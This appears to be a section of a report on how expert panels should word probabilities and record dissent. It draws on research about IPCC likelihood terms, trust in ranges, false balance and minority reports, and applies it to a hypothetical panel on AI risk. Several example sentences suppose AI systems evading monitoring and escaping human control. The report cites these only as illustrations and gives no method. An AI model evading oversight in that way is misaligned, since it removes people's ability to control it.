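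They then repeated the test in a larger study, published in 2014, that covered 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results, and the grant record on Grantome lists 10,792 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, and in every sample they placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the public's mean estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%. The mean exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people who misread a term for probabilities near zero can only miss upwards. The median of 33% in the Illinois study does not have this weakness, and it is still more than three times the official maximum.

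Translation adds to the confusion. According to *Lost in translation*, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's intended meanings, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from reader to reader. This matters for a panel like the UN's, which writes for governments that work in many languages.

Evidence is mixed on whether readers' own beliefs affect how they interpret hedged wording. In the Illinois study, people who worried more about the environment tended to give higher figures for "very likely", but not for the other terms. The 2014 study listed readers' prior views, including their politics, among several reasons why so few answers matched the official meanings. If beliefs do matter, a reader of an AI report who considers human extinction by AI to be science fiction might take "plausible" to mean one in a thousand, while a worried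 reader might take it to mean one in four.

Even a reader who has memorised the scale may not learn enough from a term to make a decision. The government in the earlier example will pay for precautions if the risk is above 5%. "Very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 10%, so the government cannot tell from that term whether to pay for them.

### Printing the number beside the word

The IPCC prints its table of what each term means in every report, but readers seldom look at it. In the 2014 study, participants who could click through to the table did so about one time in eight. When the researchers put the official range in brackets after each term, the share of answers that matched the IPCC's meanings rose on average from 27% to 40%. Participants also distinguished the terms better, and speakers of different languages gave more similar answers.

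In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found a larger improvement with terms from American intelligence reports, whose official ranges do not overlap. They recruited 924 people, about half of them Australian, and measured how far each person's range for a term overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the numbers in brackets. Giving readers a link to a table of the official ranges, or a box that appeared when they hovered over the term, made little difference.

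Budescu has also proposed changing the official ranges to match everyday usage. When the researchers scored British and Australian answers against ranges based on how Americans use the same words, consistency was about 40%, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. But part of this gain is automatic, because answers are more likely to fall within the wider new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which would also give readers less information.

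Numbers also cause problems. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, reports that some readers take the top of a range to be the correct value, while others base their decision on the bottom alone. In one study, nearly half of the participants who saw a range put off a decision to wait for more information, although waiting was costly. Dhami and Mandel still conclude that precise numbers are clearer than words when a decision matters. They also reject the common argument that words are easier for people who are bad at maths, noting that these people tend to understand probability words less well too.

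### When "unlikely" sounds like an argument

A hedge can also affect how much disagreement readers think there is. People often say "that's unlikely" to someone who has just suggested the opposite. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues suspected that readers therefore associate such wording with disagreement in scientific reports too. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes the eight experiments, with 4,150 people, that they ran to find out.

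In one experiment, 481 British residents imagined a scientist at a round-table discussion who described a rise in temperature as either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Participants gave the two phrases similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". The round table may have encouraged people to imagine an argument, so the researchers also used newspaper headlines and statements attributed to the IPCC. Readers again inferred less agreement from "unlikely", and they also inferred less from it than from a stated probability of 10–33%.

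If all the members of a panel on AI risk put a risk at 10%, calling it "unlikely" could make readers suspect that the members disagree. A panel split between 1% and 31% could use the same word. Readers who suspected disagreement would then be right by accident, but they wouldn't learn how far apart the estimates were.

Positive phrases also draw attention to the chance that the event will happen. In an earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues describe, players of a computer game were more likely to evacuate when told that a landslide had "a small probability" than when told it was "unlikely". Dhami and Mandel point out that the extra caution produces more false alarms. Whether that is a drawback depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed disaster, which a panel cannot settle through its choice of words.

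### How experts and officials read the terms

IPCC authors understand the scales better than the public, but their interpretations still often fall outside the official limits. Kause and colleagues asked them what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely" when each term came with "high confidence" or "medium confidence". With high confidence, 50% of the ranges for "likely" and 42% of those for "very unlikely" lay inside the official limits. With medium confidence, the figures fell to 18% and 20%. As a rough comparison, 16% of the Illinois volunteers who could consult the table gave a range inside the limits for "likely", and about 8% did so for "very unlikely". Kause and colleagues mistakenly give the range for "very likely" at one point as 66–100%, which is the range for "likely".

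The authors' answers also moved towards 50% when the confidence level dropped from high to medium. Under the IPCC's rules they should not have, because "likely" means at least 66% at any confidence level. The shift suggests that many authors blend the likelihood and confidence scales, and some had said in earlier interviews that they considered the two interchangeable. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, also notes criticism that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

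Readers can reasonably blend likelihood and confidence into a single estimate. Suppose a report calls an event "very unlikely (medium confidence)", and a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the finding is sound and the event's probability is 5%. If the finding is unsound, the reader would put the probability at 50%. The reader's overall estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, which is above the IPCC's 10% limit for "very unlikely". The report's writers can then no longer predict what number people will take from the sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tried to avoid this by reserving likelihood terms mostly for findings with high or very high confidence, but IPCC authors have not always followed that guidance.

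Dhami and Mandel report that national security practitioners misread the probability terms in intelligence reports in the same direction as the public misreads the IPCC's, guessing too low for high probabilities and too high for low ones. In one study, precise numbers made national security officials more willing to look for further information but did not lead them to take bigger risks or become overconfident.

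Government delegates also argue about the terms when they approve IPCC summaries line by line. Jessica O'Reilly, who co-wrote the interview study of the ice-sheet authors, describes the 2021 session in *Part IV* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), a set of chapters on how the IPCC works. A Saudi delegate argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely", though the official threshold for "likely" is 66%. O'Reilly thinks Saudi Arabia used questions about calibrated language partly to slow the meeting down, so the delegate may not have been confused. An AI panel that adopts fixed terms should expect governments to bargain over them.

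### "May", "plausible" and "some experts"

Readers have even more room to interpret hedges that have no official meaning. Dhami and Mandel report that, for some physicians, "possible" covers a span of 63 percentage points. Adding an adjective narrows the meaning, but the phrase can still be inaccurate for very small risks. The British participants in Juanchich's first two experiments took "a small possibility" to mean 15% to 19% on average, so a panel that used the phrase for a 1% risk would make it seem many times larger.

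"May" is vaguer still, because readers cannot tell from it what kind of doubt the writer has. "AI agents may evade monitoring" could mean that they sometimes do, that every member of the panel puts the chance at 20%, or that only half the members expect it. "Plausible" could mean that an event has a substantial probability or only that somebody has described how it might happen. "Cannot be ruled out" is true of any event with a probability above zero.

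On a panel of forty, "some experts" could mean three members or twenty. "Many" depends on what the writer expected, so twelve of the forty might be many if the writer had expected two. "Most" means more than half, but readers also need to know whom the writer counted.

None of the experiments above used sentences about AI risk, and none measured what share of experts readers infer from "some", "many" or "most". AI reports should not use their exact percentages, because people read the same probability word differently when the subject or the severity of the outcome changes. The finding that readers differ widely is safer to apply, since researchers have made it in medicine, law and intelligence as well as climate science. People also tend not to notice that others read a word differently, so a panel could unanimously approve "plausible" while each member had a different probability in mind.

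Juanchich and colleagues asked participants how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with a statement. An AI panel of forty members could easily test its own wording in a similar way, by showing a draft to fifty officials and asking how many members they think hold each view. If the answers range from five to thirty-five, the draft should state how many members hold each view.

### Rewriting a hedged sentence

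The best-supported rule is to print a number beside a probability word each time it appears, since readers ignore tables and footnotes. Putting the number before the word may also help. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which forecasters who turned out to be wrong lost more credibility if they had written "unlikely, 20%" than if they had put the number first.

Writers should also define the event before they give its probability. Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about vaguely described "extreme" nights and days than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. A definition of loss of control would include a date and whether people could regain control.

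The remaining rules are based more on the logic of the scales than on experiments. Writers should rate evidence and agreement separately, replace "some experts" with a count, and give each group's estimate when the members are split.

The panel with seven members at 1% and three at 31% might first write:

> Some experts believe that AI systems could escape human control, which is unlikely but cannot be ruled out (low confidence).

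It could instead write:

> Seven of the ten members estimate about a 1% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI systems by 2040, and three estimate about 31%. Direct evidence is limited. The seven expect monitoring to catch dangerous systems in time, while the three expect such systems to evade it.

The new version is more than twice as long, and editors of a summary will want to cut it. They could move the reasons to the chapter, but they should keep both estimates and how many members gave each, because readers can't work those out from the word "unlikely".

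## What visible disagreement does to readers' beliefs and trust

Many scientists worry that readers will take disagreement for ignorance and put off acting, and a panel that prints "seven members say 1% and three say 31%" runs that risk. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on how readers react, mostly about climate, health and official statistics. The reactions depend heavily on the kind of doubt the experts admit to.

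### Three ways to admit doubt

The ten-member panel could give readers a numerical range ("between 1% and 31%"), say that knowledge is incomplete ("researchers do not yet know how well monitoring will work"), or report that experts disagree ("some members expect monitoring to work and others expect it to fail"). Experimenters have often called all three "uncertainty", which helps explain why their results seemed contradictory.

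Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty readers saw. The experiments came from 48 articles and book chapters, 17 of which reported negative effects when experts or evidence conflicted. Gustafson and Rice found no positive effects from such conflict and no negative effects from ranges or probabilities. Admitting gaps in knowledge had mixed effects.

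Their table of results includes an exception to each rule. In a study of electromagnetic fields, conflict improved readers' view of the state of scientific knowledge. In a study of chemical hazards, ranges made readers trust the source more but think it less expert. Many of the experiments used small groups of students, so some of the results may not hold up.

Some of the "negative" effects were not harmful. In seven of the 17 publications, only the experts' perceived certainty or the readers' own certainty fell. A reader who learns that experts disagree and concludes that they are less certain as a group has understood the message. A panel should worry more about readers who trust it less because it was open about disagreement, or who misjudge how many experts hold each view.

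Effects here are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual readers differ. In the pooled results of experiments available by mid-2024, conflict among experts lowered readers' attitudes towards the scientific claim by 0.12 standard deviations. The average reader who saw the conflict would rank at about the 45th percentile of those who did not. Conflict had no clear effect on credibility. Ranges lowered attitudes by a similar amount, 0.15, but only three experiments had measured this.

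### Ranges cost little trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on ranges. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence explaining that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. They all then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

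| What participants saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four online experiments, adding a range to a number lowered readers' trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and left their trust in its source practically unchanged. Adding a sentence that said the number was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Readers also thought the number was much more uncertain when they saw the sentence, perhaps because it gave no limits and they imagined wide ones.

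Trust also depended on whether the range came with a central figure. In the third experiment, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Although the top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom, people trusted the number about as much as when they saw no range. They trusted the numbers less when the article gave only the range. A panel should therefore print a central figure beside its range, although a split panel would have to choose between the mean and the median.

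Van der Bles and her colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website. In October 2019, the site randomly showed visitors one of three versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the main figure noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

Later research supports this. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023) tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and none in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, 2026) combined 28 studies of several kinds of uncertainty and found no overall effect on trust in the source, as 23 of the studies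 had found individually. But most of the studies used invented communicators, and people may react differently to an organisation they already like or dislike.

A split panel should be careful about relying on van der Bles's results. The ranges in those experiments described the margin of error in one organisation's figure, so readers had no reason to suspect that experts disagreed. A panel that prints "1% to 31%" may keep readers' trust partly because they mistake disagreement among its members for uncertainty that the members share.

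### Why conflict bothers people more than vagueness

Suppose two doctors each tell a patient that a treatment has a 25% to 75% chance of working. Two other doctors disagree with each other, one saying 25% and the other 75%. The patient could reasonably use 50% as a best guess in both cases, but most people would rather hear from the first pair.

In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred a pair of vague but consistent messages to a pair of precise but conflicting ones, even when the pairs were equally informative and the sources equally believable. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcome was bad, however, participants were almost evenly split between preferring conflict and preferring vagueness. Readers may therefore mind conflict about AI catastrophes less than the general finding suggests.

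Experts can lose credibility in the same way. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that people trusted experts less when half of them said that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. But the review describes another study in which people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers, rather than the scientists who had done the work, pointed out its uncertainties. The outside criticism may have reassured readers that somebody was checking the work.

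Aversion to conflicting information also depends on what people can compare it with. In the experiments in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They treated the uncertain payment the same way whether its odds came from conflicting sources or from a vague range. They overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting version only when they had to choose between the two versions of the same uncertain payment.

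An official normally reads only the published report, while the panel's members and the governments reviewing its text compare a vague draft with one that shows the experts' disagreement. Seeing both may make them dislike the second draft more than its eventual readers would, and overestimate how much it would reduce those readers' trust. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real panel, but it is a reason to show each draft to a separate group of readers instead of relying on the writers' instincts.

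Experts who sound certain can also have too much influence. Baillon et al. (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources that are certain when others are not. A member who writes that AI systems "will never" escape control could sway readers more than a colleague who carefully explains an estimate of 31%. Asking every member for a probability makes this less likely, because few people will write 0% or 100%.

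### Quoting both sides

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute, which can make a tiny minority look like half the field. Media critics call this false balance. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether adding the number of experts who hold each view is enough to correct that impression.

The first three studies used films. All participants saw how many critics had given each unnamed film a positive, mixed or negative review, and some also read excerpts from one very positive and one very negative review. Everyone then estimated the film's overall score. Those who had read the excerpts distinguished less clearly between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two studies, and 0.59 in the other, where participants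 had to rate each excerpt first. Paying more attention to the excerpts apparently made the distortion worse.

Koehler then used real answers from a panel of prominent American economists. Participants saw the percentages for one of four statements, and some also read a comment from each side.

| Subject of the statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax costs less than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
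| Higher taxi fares at busy times benefit consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled people to find work | 38% | 27% | 36% |

On the two questions where nearly all the economists agreed, participants who read the comments thought there was less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to how participants saw the two divided questions. It didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments. The distortion was clearest when participants rated the general level of agreement. When they predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, it was too small to be statistically reliable.

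The order of the comments affected views on policy. Participants rated whether there was enough agreement to guide policy at an average of 3.25 out of 5 when the supporting comment came first, and 2.87 when the opposing comment came first. Putting dissenters first could therefore make readers less willing to act on the majority view.

Quoting both sides misleads readers most when the minority is very small. If 38 of a panel's 40 members hold one view, giving each side a paragraph will make the panel look more divided than it is, even with the count beside it. A seven-to-three split leaves less agreement to hide. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a partial remedy from climate experiments, in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the wider consensus. A panel can do the same by stating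 in a full sentence that nearly all members hold the main view before explaining why two do not.

### Agreement, belief and support for policy

Most people cannot check climate science themselves, so they use agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong the evidence is. Rode et al. (2021) describe a theory based on this, the gateway belief model. In this model, people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans. They then worry more about it, which makes them more willing to support climate policies.

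Experiments support the first step much more strongly than the later ones. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, messages about a scientific consensus raised readers' estimates of how many scientists agree by about 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their belief in the facts by only about 0.12. Compared with readers who saw no such message, the average reader who saw one would rank at the 71st percentile for estimated agreement and the 55th for belief.

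Psychologists disagree about how much this change in belief increases support for policies. If support rose by 0.06 standard deviations, half as much as belief did, a policy with 50% support would gain about two percentage points. Defenders of consensus messages point out that the messages are cheap and can reach millions of people. Critics reply that people who distrust climate scientists have little reason to care how many of them agree.

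A study's design can influence its result. Rode et al. distinguish studies that question the same people before and after a message from those that compare separate groups. In before-and-after studies, participants may notice what the researchers want and repeat the percentage they have just read. In surveys, it can be hard to tell cause from effect. Ding, Maibach and colleagues found in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (2011) that Americans who thought scientists disagreed were less supportive of climate policy, but people who already opposed the policy may have chosen to believe that scientists disagreed.

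*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports the experiment that most directly supports the case against printing dissent. Aklin and Urpelainen varied the share of experts who agreed about environmental policy, using figures such as 60%, 80% and 98%, and concluded that even modest dissent reduced public support. But Gustafson and Rice report that this effect held only among people who already trusted scientists. Among those who did not, more agreement reduced support, perhaps because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion.

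It is debatable whether the main effect is harmful. Agreement among 80% of experts is weaker evidence than agreement among 98%, so a reader who becomes a little less supportive of a policy may be responding sensibly. That reaction would be a mistake if the policy made sense even on the minority's view, for example because it is a cheap precaution.

Dissent can also increase support for precautions against AI risk. In the climate experiments, the dissenters played down a danger that the majority warned of, but on the ten-member panel the dissenters are more worried than the majority. A reader who learns of their estimate should become more willing to pay for precautions, so hiding the split to encourage action would backfire.

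### When a confident message turns out to be wrong

A panel that hides its doubts may keep readers' trust until new evidence contradicts it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested this on 328 British adults. Participants read either a certain or an uncertain version of a government representative's announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, and then read conflicting information. Among those who had seen the certain version, intention to get vaccinated fell by 0.34 standard deviations more than in the other group, and trust in the government also fell more.

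*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a later overview, reports that the uncertain version had not necessarily reduced trust in the government to begin with. Dries, McDowell and colleagues found a similar benefit in *When evidence changes*, an experiment with 800 people. Participants read a statement from an invented health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and later learned that the finding had changed. The authority lost less trust if it had communicated its uncertainty at the start.

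Whether admitting doubt increases trust in a panel depends partly on how likely its finding is to change. Suppose that admitting doubt lowers trust by 0.1 standard deviations immediately but prevents a loss of 0.3 if the finding is later overturned. Admitting doubt then leaves the panel with more trust on average if the chance of a reversal is above one in three. Judgments about AI can go out of date quickly, as the forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad did.

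These experiments compared certain with uncertain statements by a single authority, and participants learned about the new evidence soon after the first message. None tested whether publishing a minority view protects trust in a panel in the same way. It might, because readers could see that some members had given the right warning, but readers might also ask why the majority had ignored it.

### Experiments with readers about AI

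We found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary how much AI experts agree and then measure readers' trust or support for policy. The closest research concerns persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at an event at Harvard University. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards and none gave a lower one. On average, attendees also became more confident in their views, including those whose estimates had not changed.

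After the event, 96% of the attendees who answered both surveys agreed to some degree that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll. People who choose to attend such events are probably more concerned than the public, and the survey did not vary what they heard about expert opinion. The results suggest newcomers' views on AI risk can shift quickly, which makes it more important to know how they react to a divided panel.

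An AI panel could run the missing experiment itself by randomly giving each reader one of four summaries of the same seven-to-three split: a vague sentence, a range, a count, or a count with each side's reasons. Readers would then estimate how many members held each view, rate their trust in the panel and say which precautions they would support. Detecting a difference in trust of 0.15 standard deviations between two versions would take about 700 readers per version. With fifty officials divided between two versions, the panel could detect only a very large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, but it could still learn whether they understood the split.

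### Which disclosures cost trust, and among whom

People who already hold strong views may react differently from others. In one experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, reports of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made vaccine supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed. In another, people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate research than people who expected science to deliver absolute truths.

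The evidence on prior beliefs is less consistent for other kinds of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the match between the evidence and readers' beliefs mattered. They had expected admissions of uncertainty to reduce trust more among readers who already agreed with the evidence. A panel's caveats might therefore reduce trust most among its strongest supporters.

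| What a report prints | Likely effect | Readers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| A central figure with a range | Slightly less trust in the figure, almost none lost in the panel | Unclear, because studies differ on whether prior beliefs matter |
| A sentence saying only that the figure is uncertain | Noticeably less trust in the figure, slightly less in the panel | Unclear for the same reason |
| The share of experts on each side | Weaker belief in the majority view, often with good reason | People who trust scientists; those who don't may react the other way |
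| One comment from each side | Agreement looks weaker than it is, even beside a count | Readers of reports on questions where nearly all experts agree |

Almost all of this evidence comes from the public, whereas consensus reports on AI are mainly for officials and their advisers. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026) suggests that trust may depend on whether scientists show as much uncertainty as knowledgeable readers will tolerate. An adviser who already knows that AI experts disagree could easily trust a panel less for sounding unanimous. On present evidence, the safest way to present disagreement to such readers is to report how many panel members gave each estimate, followed by each side's reasons.

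## Recording dissent and keeping it in the summary

A panel member may still think a report is wrong even if it includes every estimate and every camp's reasons. Several official bodies have rules for this, and most let the member publish an objection. The rules differ on where the objection appears, which matters because many people who act on a report read only its first few pages.

### Three sets of rules

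The US National Academies, a non-governmental institution chartered by Congress, convene committees of roughly 10 to 20 experts to advise the government. Any committee member may write a dissent. The rules for dissents appear in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). They allow up to 5,000 words in an appendix, which the introduction and table of contents must mention. The dissenter must stay within the committee's assignment and not misrepresent the majority. The rules do not require the majority to respond. The academies regard a dissent as a last resort because they expect committees to discuss disagreements openly in the main text. These rules are not recent, and the academies' current guidelines for reviewers do not mention dissent, although the right may still exist elsewhere.

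Readers can easily miss dissent in an appendix. Dissenters from the National Academies' 1992 report on research integrity complained in their *Minority Statement* (1992) that the report was unbalanced in its treatment of scientists and equivocal in defining misconduct, but their statement comes after the bibliography.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food. Its panels have 15 to 25 members and decide by majority vote. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires them to record minority opinions, and EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2020) explains how. Dissenters must put their names to the objection, give arguments, and identify the text they dispute, no later than the meeting at which the panel is due to vote. The objection then becomes part of the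 published opinion. The panel must discuss it and record its comments in the minutes, so readers have to look in a second document for the majority's response.

One EFSA dissent anticipated the authority's later position. In 2010 a panel kept the existing safe daily limit for bisphenol A, a chemical in food packaging, but one member argued that new studies left enough doubt to make the limit temporary. In 2015 EFSA cut the limit by more than nine-tenths and called it temporary. In 2023 it cut the limit again, by a factor of 20,000. The European Medicines Agency disagreed with the second cut. When the two agencies disagree like this, EU law requires them either to resolve the disagreement or to publish a joint document explaining it.

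American intelligence agencies also have a long tradition of recording dissent. In a National Intelligence Estimate, they give the president and Congress their joint judgment on a question. The head of an agency can dissent from the estimate, but an individual analyst can't. Dissents used to appear in footnotes and now often appear in the main text.

| Body | Who may dissent | Where the dissent appears | Must the majority answer? |
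|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Any committee member | An appendix, with a mention in the introduction and contents | No |
| EFSA | Any panel member | Inside the published opinion | The panel must discuss it and record its comments in the minutes |
| US intelligence estimates | Heads of agencies | A footnote, a box or the main text | No |

None of these procedures guarantees a dissent a place in the summary.

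### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war against Iraq, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies wrote it in under three weeks and delivered a classified document of about 90 pages on 1 October. In the "Key Judgments", a summary of about five pages, most agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Three agencies objected to parts of the estimate.

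| Dissenter | Objection | Place in the secret estimate | What the public version said |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's intelligence bureau | The evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme | A box at the end of the Key Judgments | "Most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme |
| Energy Department | The aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for enriching uranium | The Key Judgments and the main text | "Some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons |
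| Air Force intelligence | Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, although they could carry chemical or biological weapons | The Key Judgments | Nothing about the objection |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" | An annex, about 60 pages after the discussion of uranium | Nothing about the claims or the objection |

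The CIA released the public version on 4 October. It dropped phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read like facts, and it did not name the dissenting agencies. In its 2004 report on prewar intelligence, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that these cuts had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The committee added that the agencies dissenting on the tubes and the drones were widely regarded as the government's main experts on those subjects.

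Members of Congress could read the secret estimate in guarded rooms. *The Washington Post* reported in April 2004, citing aides who looked after the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the summary. The House authorised the war by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had read the whole estimate and voted against. He later wrote that the public version left out the dissents he had seen.

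The objection about African uranium shows most clearly what can happen to a dissent outside the summary. The State Department's bureau had followed the procedure for recording its objection, but the people who most needed to see it did not look there. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. That July, White House officials acknowledged that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had read the entire estimate.

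After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, so the State Department's bureau had been right to doubt that it had. But they also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and no agency had dissented from the judgment that Iraq had them. Reading every dissent would therefore not have alerted legislators to that error. We can't tell whether placing the dissents more prominently would have changed the vote.

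Agencies have since shown that a dissent can fit into a public summary. The first key judgment in the 2007 estimate on Iran was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, and it named two bodies that had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. A 2021 summary on the origins of COVID-19 took only a few lines to report how many agencies held each view. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure with low confidence, one agency leaned towards a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not agree on either explanation.

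### When governments approve the summary

Governments have to approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. At the end of an assessment, their delegates meet the authors, usually for about a week. The chair puts a sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and discussion continues until nobody objects. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing each line. If delegates cannot reach consensus, they can have their differing views recorded under the IPCC's rules.

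Government approval can remove information about how sure the authors are. At the 2007 session on climate impacts, the authors had written with "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting many natural systems on every continent. Delegates from China and Saudi Arabia wanted to lower the confidence level, and some authors protested. The final sentence gave no confidence level.

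Subjects that are awkward for governments can disappear almost entirely from the summary. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the IPCC's 2014 chapter on international cooperation, described how this happened to his subject in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Delegates insisted on removing any text that troubled even one government, and almost 75% of the section was deleted. Stavins suggested that the result was a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. At the same session, delegates also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because such groups could influence who would have to cut emissions.

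Stavins was defending a chapter he had helped to write, and his section was unusually political. A broader study, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), compared successive drafts of several summaries and found that they generally grew longer during government review and approval. Delegates often ask what a sentence means or ask for an example, and the authors' answers can make the text clearer. Governments that have argued over every line also find it harder to disown the summary.

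The full chapters still contain what is cut from the summary, as the secret Iraq estimate did. A panel on AI that needs governments' approval could also publish the authors' last draft of the summary beside the approved text. Anyone could then see which sentences governments had removed, and a government that wanted to delete a minority's estimate would have to do so in public.

### Dissent as a political tool

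Dissenters can abuse these procedures too. A company might get a sympathetic expert onto a panel so that it can quote the expert's dissent, and a stubborn member might threaten a separate statement to win concessions on the main text. In *Minority Reports*, the philosopher Dang (2023) recommends publishing dissent anyway, but calls capture by special interests perhaps the most pressing objection. Dang's main safeguard is to have both the majority and the minority sign their positions, so readers can look up who signed each one.

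So far, dissents have not multiplied as feared. Between 1977 and 2013, panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote more than 160 consensus reports on medical questions and could include minority statements. Dang found that they did so only three times. The Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether smiling makes people happier, also promised its members space for dissent, and none of them needed it. Several had begun as opponents, and the organisers thought the promise had made people more willing to take part. However, dissents may also be rare because dissenting takes work and annoys colleagues.

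In 2025 the US Energy Department commissioned a report devoted to a minority view on climate change. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for criticising mainstream climate science, including Judith Curry, whose account of the ice-sheet dispute appeared earlier. In about two months they wrote *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025). They argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The department published the report in July, on the same day that the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw the legal finding behind federal limits on greenhouse gases.

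More than 85 scientists responded in September with a review of over 400 pages, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp. They found errors, selective citation and misrepresented studies throughout the report, and concluded that it was unfit to inform policy. Later that month, a National Academies committee called the evidence that greenhouse gases harm health and welfare "beyond scientific dispute". Environmental organisations had already sued over how the department set up the group. The department dissolved the group, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees.

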